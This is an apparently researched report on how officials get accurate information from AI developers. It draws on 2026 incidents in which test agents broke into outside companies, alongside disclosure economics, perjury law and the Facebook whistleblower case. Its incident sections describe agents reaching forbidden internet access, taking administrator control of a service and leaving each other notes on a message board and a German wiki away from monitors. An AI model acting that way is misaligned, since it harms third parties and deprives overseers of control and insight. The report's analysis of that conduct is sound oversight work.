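# Which forms of official inquiry get accurate information from AI developers

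## What AI developers know about their models' risks, and who can ask

Official inquiry into AI developers is the effort by legislatures, regulators and prosecutors to find out what companies know about the dangers of the AI systems they build. It mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These companies run most of the tests on their own models, keep the records of what the models did, and employ most of the people who can interpret those records. Officials can question an executive at a public hearing, send written questions, take a private briefing, order the company to hand over documents, assign professional investigators to the case, or get investigators inside the company. Some of these methods have the force of law, while others depend on the company's goodwill.

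What AI developers know about their models' risks, and who can ask them about it, became a practical question in the summer of 2026, when several developers' models broke into outside companies' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Officials learned of this from company blog posts and the press. There is also an unusually detailed public account of who inside a developer knew what, and when.

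### What it means for a company to know

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) first made the break-in public on 16 July 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had found that its network had been broken into by a swarm of AI agents (models that work on their own over many steps). It had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know whose model was behind them. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI staff realised on 20 July that the agents were OpenAI's, and OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July.

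OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the dates when people at the company learned that its models were getting around their restrictions. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a makeshift message board, where agents left notes for one another, and saw agents reaching the internet where the rules forbade it. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and noticed the message board, but on-call staff told them the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders to another alert discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. The leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board, which responders had identified eight days earlier. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face began within the week.

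The statement "OpenAI knew in June" is therefore correct only if "OpenAI" includes the on-call staff and not just the heads of incident response. This ambiguity has already affected the public record. In early August, Fortune (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI researchers, the models had used the message board before the breach without the company's knowledge. Three weeks later, OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams had seen it in May. The researchers may well have been honest and simply unaware of what another team had seen.

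Anthropic held a full record of a break-in by one of its models for about three months without anyone noticing. The record was in a transcript, which logs an agent's instructions, reasoning and actions, and the results of those actions. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, after OpenAI's announcement. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, the earliest dating to April. An official who had asked in June whether Claude had ever attacked an outside company could have received a sincere but wrong answer.

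### The kinds of evidence a developer holds

Evaluation results are the easiest evidence to ask for. Developers test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release, and they publish part of what they find. But a test covers only what its designers thought to check. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared when the company's own staff used a new long-running model and that its existing evaluations had not captured. Anthropic similarly admitted that its pre-release checks gave no warning of the summer's incidents, partly because it had never set a model a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within bounds. A good inquiry can establish that a developer never ran a particular test, but no inquiry can obtain the missing result.

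Transcripts are the most direct record of events, but there are far too many for people to read. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million. They also need interpreting, and the interpretation can change. In July Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' conduct. The instructions had told Claude that it had no internet access, and in its written reasoning Claude treated the real systems it met as part of the exercise. In September Anthropic withdrew that interpretation because it had relied too much on what the model wrote about itself. By then its researchers had re-run Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst case, from various points in the transcript with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. A demand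 for documents in July would have produced the transcript and the mistaken interpretation, but not the better one, which depended on an experiment Anthropic had not yet run.

Incident reviews, which a company writes after something has gone wrong, are easier for an outsider to use than internal messages because they put the events in order, but the people who write them work for the company or its lawyers. Outside counsel took part in OpenAI's response, along with technical experts the company had retained to assist counsel, an arrangement that can bring working papers under legal privilege. Internal messages are scattered and hard to follow, but people wrote them before anyone was asking about the events. OpenAI has disclosed that on-call staff saw no need to stop the test on 27 June. It has not explained who took part in that decision, what information they had, or whether anyone objected.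 Messages from that day, if they survive, would be the best evidence on those points.

Some of the relevant knowledge is held outside the developer. Irregular, a firm that builds and runs cybersecurity tests for AI companies, ran the tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered other companies' systems. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about another incident involving OpenAI's models, which OpenAI (2026) made public on 4 August. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Irregular says it notified all the developers concerned in late July. For several weeks, Irregular knew more about the extent of the problem across the industry than the public did, and probably more than any single developer.

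### The four parts of accuracy

It helps to judge separately whether a developer's answer is true, complete, timely and open to checking, because an answer can be good in one respect and poor in another. Suppose an official had asked Anthropic at the end of July 2026 how many times its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. The company's published findings amount to an answer of three incidents, in a review of 141,006 runs, with the earliest in April.

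The answer accurately reported what the review had found, but it undercounted the incidents because Anthropic's search had missed a set of transcripts. Those transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million of those with signs of internet access, and Claude's review of them turned up no further case of similar severity. The revised answer of four is much better supported, though it depends on one Claude model's reading of what other Claude models did.

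Anthropic published a week after it began looking, which is fast. But the public learned of the earliest of the three incidents about three months after it happened, and of the fourth about eight months after it happened.

Outsiders could check almost nothing in July. Anthropic had promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and was discussing a review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's staff came across the overlooked transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, so the prospect of an outside review seems to have improved the company's answer before the review began.

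### The tools, and who may use them

The *Congressional Oversight Manual* (Wilhelm, Garvey and Davis, 2021), the standard guide for the US Congress, lists hearings, depositions (sworn questioning outside a hearing) and subpoenas among Congress's legal tools. It mainly covers oversight of federal agencies, but committees use the same tools on private companies.

At a public hearing, a witness answers a committee's questions aloud, sometimes under oath. In Congress, the committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, decides in practice whether to hold one. UK select committees, cross-party groups of MPs that each follow a department or subject, hold similar sessions.

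Written questions are letters asking for answers or records by a certain date. Anyone can send one, but the letter alone does not oblige the recipient to respond. Members of the minority party rely on such letters because, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*, they cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena. In August 2026, a group of House Democrats who wanted AI chief executives to testify had to ask the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to arrange it. Johnson could not have summoned the executives himself because that power rests with committees, according to Gizmodo's *House Democrats Want Tech CEOs to Testify Under Oath*.

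In a closed briefing, a company informs officials or their staff in private and leaves no public record. Any official may request one, and the company decides how much to tell. The House Homeland Security Committee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing on 3 August.

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or to testify. Congressional committees can issue them, and many House committees let the chair do so alone. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, can use a similar order, the civil investigative demand, to obtain documents, written answers or testimony before any lawsuit begins. State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, have comparable powers under their own consumer laws. If they sue, they also gain discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. Fifteen Republican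 attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve every record of the Hugging Face incident. Such a demand protects messages and logs that a later order might reach, but it doesn't produce any information itself.

UK select committees may formally send for "persons, papers and records", but they struggle to compel anyone who stays outside the country, and most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, is better placed. The Act lets the Commission evaluate a model offered in the EU and require documents and information from its developer, wherever the developer is based.

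In a staff-led investigation, professional investigators gather records, interview witnesses and write a report. Committees, the FTC and attorneys general can all run one using their existing powers. On-site access goes further by letting outside investigators work at the company with its data, models and researchers. The EU's power to evaluate models is the closest thing to a legal right to such access. In the 2026 incidents, developers gave access to private evaluators by agreement. OpenAI, for example, brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research.

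### The incidents of summer 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had a test go wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta's incident became public when The Information, a technology news outlet, reported it, citing people familiar with the matter. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) then carried the company's confirmation.

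| Made public | What happened | Who detected it | Who disclosed it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Break-in at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, without knowing whose agents they were | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The same break-in, now linked to OpenAI's models | OpenAI, after an alert on 19 July and contact with Hugging Face on 20 July | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 30 July | Three incidents involving Claude models, the earliest in April | Anthropic, reviewing 141,006 runs | Anthropic | Anthropic |
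| 4 August | Actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a UK government test, 25–28 July | AISI, on 28 July | AISI, and OpenAI for its own model | AISI |
| 4 August | Break-in at a real website by an OpenAI model | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 5 August | Break-in by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Unclear; Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July | The Information, then Meta | The Information |
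| September | Fourth Claude incident, from January | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| 18 September | Break-ins at three companies by Google's Gemini, in May | Unclear; Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July | The Wall Street Journal, then Google | Sabin |

Hugging Face, the victim in the initial case, disclosed it before the company involved did, and Meta confirmed its incident after a press report. The Next Web was therefore wrong to write in August that the company involved had disclosed every incident itself. Meta's account also left basic facts unclear, and Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) wrote to the company on 7 August to ask, among many other things, when and how it had first detected the activity. The Next Web was right that no regulator caught any of the incidents, though AISI, a testing body, caught one during its own test.

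OpenAI's own monitoring produced an alert on 19 July, but staff recognised the link to the break-in only after comparing credentials with Hugging Face. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review. Irregular learned of the problem through that review and warned other developers within days. If Hugging Face had been less watchful, much of this might have stayed unnoticed in the logs, since victims do not reliably detect break-ins. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had detected nothing.

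Companies have not always disclosed the incidents they knew about. In September the public learned that OpenAI's agents had also been using a German wiki as a message board. Stan (2026) reports in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that two outside researchers found some 15,000 edits by searching the open web, and that OpenAI had known of the May incident without disclosing it. OpenAI acknowledged the episode on 5 September and conceded that such incidents called for more transparency, Reuters reported in *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but the code's time limits for reporting incidents do not cover this kind of event, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

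Google knew about Gemini's three break-ins in July but deliberately published nothing about them until The Wall Street Journal approached it in September, according to press reports collected by Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger. Google said the incidents did not warrant public disclosure because Gemini had not harmed the companies and had stopped each time it identified the target as real.

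## Why a company would answer truthfully

Google published nothing about Gemini's break-ins until a newspaper asked. When an official asks a company a question, it can stay quiet only by refusing to answer, and a false answer may be a crime. Many companies would tell the truth anyway, because the people who write the answers are often honest. But officials can't rely on that when the truth would hurt the company, so it helps to work out when a purely self-interested company would still answer truthfully.

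### What concealment costs

Suppose a company knows something damaging about one of its models. Concealing it brings a gain, G, which is whatever the truth would have cost: a delayed release, say, or a lawsuit. Someone discovers the concealment with probability p. If that happens, the company suffers losses R, such as a damaged reputation and stricter treatment by regulators, and there is a further probability s that it also pays a legal penalty F. Concealment pays if

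G > p(sF + R)

In an example with invented numbers, admitting that a model broke into another company's systems would cost a developer $50 million. If the developer conceals the break-in, there is a 10% chance that someone finds out, in which case it loses $200 million in business and has a 5% chance of paying a $10 million fine. The expected cost of concealment is 0.10 × (0.05 × $10 million + $200 million), or $20.05 million, so concealment is cheaper than admission. Multiplying the fine by ten would add only $450,000 to that cost, because the developer would rarely pay it. Raising the chance of discovery to 25% would make admission slightly cheaper.

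An oath, a demand for documents and a public setting affect different terms. The table applies each one separately to the same example, and the sizes of the changes are also illustrative.

| Change | Terms affected | Gain from concealment | Expected cost | Does concealment pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $50m | $20.05m | Yes |
| The witness answers under oath | s rises from 5% to 10% | $50m | $20.10m | Yes |
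| The company must hand over documents | p rises from 10% to 30% | $50m | $60.15m | No |
| The company answers in public | R rises from $200m to $300m, and G from $50m to $70m | $70m | $30.05m | Yes |

An oath makes a perjury charge possible and makes it harder for the witness to claim a false statement was a careless mistake, so it raises s a little. It matters more to the witness than to the company, because the witness could go to prison, while most of the gain from concealment goes to the company. Chief executives who take the risk of prison seriously have a reason to tell the truth, but also to avoid learning awkward details before they testify.

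A demand for documents raises p, because officials can compare the company's answers with what its staff wrote at the time. Publicity raises R, because a lie told on camera is more embarrassing than one told in a private meeting. It may also raise p, if employees who know the truth are watching. But publicity also raises G, because it makes the truth more damaging to admit. In the example, publicity makes concealment more attractive overall, though with other numbers it would do the opposite.

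Companies can also misjudge the chance of discovery, because they do not always control it. Outsiders could find the traces that OpenAI's agents had left on the German wiki, and Irregular knew about Google's break-ins.

The inequality covers only deliberate concealment, and has no bearing on incidents that a company has not noticed, as with Anthropic's before July.

### When silence gives bad news away

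Officials may not need penalties if they can check whatever a company tells them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller who may keep quiet or be vague but cannot lie, because buyers can check the claim afterwards. His example is a box that could hold from 0 to 100 apples. If the seller says it holds "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by giving the exact number, even when it is low.

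*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result in a model meant to cover regulated firms and their regulators as well as salesmen and customers. The decision-maker adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that the other side withholds information only when it is very unfavourable. The other side's best reply is full disclosure.

In a simple example, three developers have run the same safety test and scored 0, 50 and 100. An official knows that each has a score but not what it is. If nobody discloses, the official assumes the average, 50, for each of them. The developer with 100 therefore gains by publishing. The two silent developers then average 25, so the one with 50 publishes too. Only the developer with 0 is still silent, so the official knows its score. *BA 932 Session 5 Verifiable Disclosure with Strategic Withholding* (Jiang, 2023) applies the same process to firms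 worth anything from 0 to 1. The market's valuation of silent firms falls to 1/4, then to 1/8, and so on until every firm has disclosed.

This result suggests that a well-aimed question and a suspicious attitude would be enough to get the truth from an AI company, but it depends on strong assumptions. Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) list two of them, that the firm always has the information and everyone knows it does, and that disclosing costs nothing. Milgrom acknowledged a related assumption in his model, that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Officials questioning a frontier developer usually can't come close to verifying that.

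*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) is the classic account of why managers withhold information that would cost their firm nothing to release. The central idea, as Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, is that some managers have no information and cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

Suppose the example also includes three developers who never ran the test. The official cannot tell who they are and expects an untested model to be average, at 50. The developers with 50 and 100 still publish, while the three untested developers and the one with a score of 0 stay silent. The best estimate for a silent developer is (50 + 50 + 50 + 0) ÷ 4, or 37.5, so the developer with 0 is much better off saying nothing.

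In that example, half of the developers had run the test. If the official had reason to think that nine in ten had run it, the estimate for a silent developer would fall to 12.5, and it would fall to 0 if all of them had. So the more certain an official is that a result exists, the less a developer gains by keeping quiet. For this reason, "Do you have any evidence that your models have attacked outside systems?" is a weak question, and a developer would find it much harder to avoid answering a question about the result of a named test on a known date.

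Disclosure can also do harm, since details of how an agent broke out of a test could help attackers or competitors. Smith shows that this kind of harm gives firms with bad news another way to conceal it. If scores are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and disclosing harms the developer as much as losing 10 points, every developer with a score below 20 stays silent. The official assumes the silent developers scored 10, their average, and a developer with a score of 20 would also end up with 10 if it disclosed. Officials can reduce this harm by agreeing to receive sensitive details in private.

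A second, less noticed result in Milgrom's paper fits AI developers well. If the decision maker can absorb only a few pieces of evidence, the other side reports its most favourable ones. A developer with hundreds of millions of transcripts can give officials a hundred genuine and reassuring ones. A sensible official would assume that the rest are no better than the worst of the hundred, but would still not know how bad they are.

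Schaefer (2022) finds that leaks have an ambiguous effect on whether companies disclose bad news. More frequent leaks make information harder to hide, but they also make a company look more innocent when nothing has leaked, which gives a company with bad news more reason to stay quiet and hope nothing leaks. Officials strengthen that incentive when they treat the absence of a whistleblower as reassuring.

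### Claims that nobody can check

Much of what executives tell officials is impossible to verify even in principle, such as a claim that the company takes safety very seriously or considers a risk to be low. Economists call such statements cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the standard analysis, shows that a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's will convey only a rough range in which the truth lies.

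Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives a formula for how much information gets through. Suppose a model's true safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the developer always wants the official to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. If the official took exact figures at face value, the developer would add 10 to them, so the official can't rely on exact figures. The developer can credibly convey only whether the true figure is above or below 30. An official who hears "below" assumes 15, and one who hears "above" assumes 65. A developer whose true figure is exactly 30 wants the official to believe 40, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Developers below 30 do better by saying "below", and those above 30 by saying "above". If the developer wants to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the official learns nothing.

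The formula also shows that officials learn more when they and the developer want similar things. A developer that shares an official's worry about a danger, or wants help with it, will give more detailed answers even when nobody can check them.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as ends of a continuum, with most real communication somewhere in between. Laws against false statements are meant to move official inquiries towards the verifiable end by penalizing lies, even when the listener cannot check them immediately.

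### The law on false and refused answers

Four federal offences matter most in the United States.

| Offence | What the law forbids | Does it require an oath? | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perjury | Wilfully giving false testimony on a material matter | Yes | Five years |
| False statements | Knowingly giving Congress or a federal agency materially false information, or covering up a material fact by a trick or scheme | No | Five years |
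| Obstruction | Corruptly obstructing a congressional inquiry or an agency proceeding, including by withholding or destroying documents | No | Five years |
| Contempt of Congress | Wilfully defying a committee's subpoena | No | One year |

Perjury is the narrowest of these. According to Wilhelm and colleagues, enough committee members, normally two in the House and one in the Senate, must be in the room when the witness makes the false statement. A false statement made only to staff does not count unless the committee has authority to take sworn depositions and has formally allowed one. The Supreme Court held in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if it is evasive and misleading. The questioner has to notice the evasion and ask again, which is difficult for a legislator with five minutes and little technical knowledge.

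The false-statements law, section 1001 of the federal criminal code, also covers unsworn answers at hearings and in interviews with committee staff. Holland & Knight's *Submitting a False Statement to Congress* warns that it covers submitted documents too. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2018) explains that the law also applies to statements made to federal agencies, so a company that lies to the FTC risks prosecution. Because an unsworn lie already carries up to five years in prison, an oath adds less than most people assume. But the law covers a congressional inquiry only if it is conducted under the authority of a committee or another official body, so a false reply to a letter from a few minority lawmakers acting on their own might fall outside it.

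A company that refuses to answer can be held in contempt. In practice, the full House or Senate votes to refer the case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. A conviction punishes the witness but may not produce the information. A civil lawsuit is better for getting it, because a judge can order the company to comply. A statute lets the Senate bring such suits, but the House has to rely on its own resolutions and on court rulings that are still open to dispute. The threat of contempt can work faster than prosecution or a lawsuit. Wilhelm and colleagues describe an investigation into the White House Travel Office in which Congress received contested documents on the day the House was due to vote on contempt. A corporation, unlike an individual, can't invoke the Fifth Amendment to avoid incriminating itself.

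All of this depends on the executive branch, because Congress cannot prosecute these offences itself or make the Justice Department do so. *Before Fauci, Here Are 8 Others Accused of Lying to Congress* (Lucas, 2021) reports that a 2007 study by P.J. Meitl counted six people convicted of lying to Congress in about sixty years. Justia Verdict's *Will Director of National Intelligence James Clapper Be Prosecuted for Lying* (2013) counts fewer than a dozen successful prosecutions in seven decades. Nobody knows how many witnesses lied in that time, so we cannot calculate s from these figures, but it must be very small.

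Meitl blamed the rarity of prosecutions for lying to Congress on a lack of political will and resources, and found that most members were bad at asking questions that would support a later prosecution. Even a clear record may not be enough to bring charges. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper, who had received the question in advance, answered "No, sir", and later called this the "least untruthful" answer he could give. The Justice Department never charged him, nor did it charge the tobacco executives who had sworn in 1994 that nicotine was not addictive. It did prosecute the baseball player Roger Clemens over his denials of steroid use, but the first trial ended in a mistrial and the second in an acquittal.

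Later cases have not made the threat of prosecution much more convincing. Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying to Congress. In October 2026, the Justice Department charged two former FBI officials, Nikki Floris and Bradley Benavides, over interviews with House committee staff in 2023. *Former FBI officials face court over Hunter Biden laptop investigation* (James, 2026) reports that prosecutors cited records, messages and witnesses that they said contradicted the interviews. Both defendants deny wrongdoing, and their lawyers called the case politically motivated. A magistrate judge then dismissed the complaint for lack of probable cause, according to The Dispute Index's *Floris and Benavides* (2026), and the department said it was weighing its options. A failed charge three years after the interview, under a different administration, is unlikely to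 persuade a company's witnesses that lying is reliably punished. Prosecutors have had some success in cases of obstructing an agency, as when a jury convicted Uber's former security chief in 2022 of obstructing an FTC investigation.

### Regulators with their own leverage

Some regulators can fine a company for giving false information without going through a prosecutor. In 2014, Facebook told the European Commission, which was reviewing its purchase of WhatsApp, that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. The Commission concluded that the matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In May 2017, it fined Facebook €110 million for giving incorrect or misleading information. Facebook said the errors were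 not intentional.

That defence would matter a great deal in an American criminal court, but EU merger law also punishes negligence, so the Commission did not have to prove a deliberate lie. This made s far higher than it is in Congress. The other terms were weaker. The fine was well under 1% of the $19 billion that Facebook had agreed to pay for WhatsApp, and the Commission left its approval of the merger in place. The Commission also learned the truth two years late, and only because WhatsApp announced the change. The case shows that a regulator can reliably punish a misleading answer, but not that a fine of this size would have produced an accurate one. The EU's AI Act sets a higher limit. The Commission may fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more, for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request.

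American regulators got Volkswagen to admit to cheating on emissions tests by withholding approval for its new diesel cars. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University found that the company's diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in official tests. For more than a year, Volkswagen told the US Environmental Protection Agency and California's air regulator that technical problems and unusual driving conditions were to blame. It recalled cars in December 2014, but California retested them and found that the emissions were still too high. The two regulators then made clear that they would not certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models for sale until the company explained the results. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software that recognised an official test and reduced emissions while the test was running.

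Regulators changed what Volkswagen stood to gain from concealment by withholding certification for its new diesel cars. The company had been hiding the truth to keep selling diesels, but now it could not sell the new ones if it kept hiding it. The regulators did not have to catch a particular employee in a lie or wait for a court. Like the buyers in Grossman's model, they treated an inadequate explanation as bad news. It helped that they had road tests the company could not explain away. US officials have no comparable leverage over frontier AI developers, because no federal law requires a company to get approval before it releases a model.

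### The incentive not to look

A serious objection to punishing companies for concealing known risks is that it may discourage them from looking for risks. A developer that never runs a test can truthfully say it has no results, and some companies have gone further and discouraged their staff from creating records.

To make the objection precise using the earlier scores, suppose that a law forces every developer with a test result to disclose it, and that everyone obeys. Any developer that discloses nothing has then not run the test, and the official assumes a score of 50 for it. A developer deciding whether to run the test can expect a score of 0, 50 or 100, which also averages 50, so on average testing does not improve the official's estimate. The cost of the test, or the risk of a lawsuit over a danger the developer knew about, is then enough reason not to test. Without the disclosure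 law, testing was more attractive because a developer could publish a good score and withhold a bad one.

Companies have other reasons to test. They want their products to work, and a model that attacks its customers is bad for business. But the objection is strongest for dangers that fall mainly on other people, because the developer gains least from early warning of them.

The best response is to require developers to test their models. They then no longer benefit from not knowing the results, because failing to test is itself an offence. This also solves the problem Dye identified, since officials know that a result must exist and can treat silence as a sign that it was bad. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to document their adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

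A duty of this kind is only as useful as the tests. A developer could comply by running easy ones, and even careful tests have blind spots, as the summer's incidents showed. Officials can reduce the first problem by choosing some tests themselves or having outsiders run them. They can also penalize developers far more for hiding a bad result than for having one, for instance by promising leniency to those that find a danger themselves and report it quickly. In the inequality, leniency lowers G because developers lose less by telling the truth, and it leaves the penalty for concealment as high as before.

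## How officials learn what to ask for

Officials can ask about a specific test on a specific date only if they know it took place. For that they need a lead, meaning information from outside the inquiry that points to a particular record, event or person. Leads come from employees, leaked papers, victims, outside researchers, lawsuits and the incident reports that some laws require. The US Senate's questioning of Facebook in 2021 shows how much a lead can change, because senators asked about the same subject before and after they got one.

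### Facebook before and after the leak

At a House hearing in March 2021, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he believed the company had researched its products' effect on children's mental health. On 4 August, Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, the leading Democrat and Republican on the Senate Subcommittee on Consumer Protection (2021), cited that answer in a letter to him. They asked six questions and wanted answers by 16 August. The questions were broad because the senators knew that research existed, but not what it was called, who had done it or what it had found.

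Facebook replied on 17 August with six pages that included none of its studies. Four weeks later, the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) described the studies, using leaked documents. On 30 September, Blumenthal read some of the questions, replies and findings aloud at a hearing (Senate Commerce Committee, *Protecting Kids Online*, 2023).

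| What the senators asked | What Facebook replied | What the leaked documents showed |
|---|---|---|
| Has your research ever found that your products can harm young people's mental health? | It was "not aware of a consensus among studies or experts" on how much screen time is excessive | A 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls" |
| Have you ever found signs of addictive or unhealthy use among young people? | According to Blumenthal, it only referred back to an earlier evasive answer | Teenagers "have an addict's narrative about their use" |
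| Will you release the results? | The research was proprietary, and confidentiality let staff discuss it frankly | Researchers had given five presentations in 18 months, and top executives had reviewed the work |

Blumenthal called the first reply "simply untrue", but experts may well have disagreed about screen time. The senators had not asked about that. In August they could see that Facebook was evading their question, but not what it was leaving out. A private meeting had revealed no more to Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who studies social media's effects on teenagers. Instagram staff briefed him at headquarters in January 2020, and he told the Journal that nobody had suggested the company had research showing a problem.

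The leak let senators ask questions that were harder to evade. At the September hearing, Senator Amy Klobuchar asked Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, whether she had known about the "one in three" finding before the Journal published it. Davis tried to discuss the finding instead, but Klobuchar kept asking until Davis said yes. Klobuchar also asked how much money Facebook expected to make over the lifetime of a user who joined before age 13. She cited no document showing that such an estimate existed, and Davis replied, without giving a figure, that the company did not think about its products that way.

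Facebook published two of its research reports the night before the hearing, but Blumenthal had already received both from the whistleblower. Davis would not commit to releasing the rest.

Davis did provide context missing from both the August reply and the Journal's article. The "one in three" figure referred to girls who already had body-image problems. Among teenage girls who had felt sad in the past month, 57% said Instagram made things better and 9% said it made them worse. Davis also said the research could not show cause and effect. Two of the company's researchers had told the Journal that causation was unclear in some of the findings and that some samples were small. The leak therefore proved that Facebook had evidence of harm to some teenagers and had left it out when asked directly, but not that Instagram was damaging teenagers' mental health overall. It also gave the company a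 reason to publish the favourable figures, so the public got a fuller account than either side would have given alone.

### What insiders can and cannot provide

The whistleblower was Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had given documents to the Journal. EPIC's *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021) notes that she had also filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. On 5 October she testified before the same subcommittee, in a hearing published in a separate volume of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023). Blumenthal asked her shortened versions of three of the August questions, and she answered each from Facebook's internal research. On addiction, for example, she said that 5 to 6% of 14-year-olds admitted both that they could not control their use and that it was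 harming their health or schoolwork.

Haugen had worked on political misinformation and counterespionage, and she told senators that she had not worked directly on data retention, ad approval or revenue from user data. She also suggested that staff bonuses were why Zuckerberg had rejected a change that would have reduced the spread of harmful posts, since the bonuses depended on a measure the change might have lowered. But she stressed that this was only an interpretation she and a Journal reporter had reached from reading the minutes. Officials can use such testimony more safely when the witness separates what she saw from what she inferred.

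Documents can also mislead people who lack the background to interpret them. Blackburn displayed a graphic from the leaked papers as evidence that Facebook was targeting younger children. Davis said the graphic came from a code on age-appropriate design. Blackburn took that as an admission that Facebook was designing for children aged 8 to 12, and her time ran out before anyone settled the point.

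An insider's motives matter too. Haugen openly wanted Congress to regulate Facebook. Others may be angry about losing a job or hope for money, since the SEC pays some whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects. A document written before the dispute is still good evidence whatever the leaker's motive, but a critic chooses which documents to copy. According to Davis, the research Haugen took was specifically about teenagers' most negative perceptions of Instagram. Officials who get a leaked study should ask for the whole series it belongs to.

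Leaks can also make the next inquiry harder. In a letter of 20 October, Senator Blumenthal's office (2021) cited a report that Facebook had clamped down on its internal message boards, where researchers had posted some of the leaked slides.

Many insiders never come forward because they have signed confidentiality agreements. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the requirement and released most former staff from it. Ordinary confidentiality clauses are still common, and an employee who is unsure whether one covers a safety concern may need to consult a lawyer before speaking to an official.

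### Leads from courts, researchers and victims

Lawsuits can produce leads years after an official first asks. In November 2023, an unsealed court filing prompted senators to write to Meta, formerly Facebook. Their letter (Senator Durbin's office, 2023) again quoted the August 2021 question and the unresponsive reply. By September 2025, new whistleblowers had come forward, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026) records a hearing on their allegations that Meta had buried research on child safety.

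Outsiders can also test a company's claims by using its product. Blumenthal's staff set up an Instagram account for a fictitious 13-year-old girl and followed some accounts about extreme dieting. Within a day, Instagram was recommending only accounts that promoted self-injury and eating disorders. Davis had testified that Facebook did not allow weight-loss advertisements aimed at young people. The Technology Transparency Project, a group that investigates technology companies, had submitted several harmful advertisements aimed at 13- to 17-year-olds, including one that encouraged anorexia. Facebook approved them for an audience of up to 9.1 million, though the group withdrew them before anyone saw them. The group's test showed that Facebook did not reliably enforce its policy, but it did not explain why. Senator Mike Lee asked Haugen about it, and she could only suggest that Facebook relied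 on automated review.

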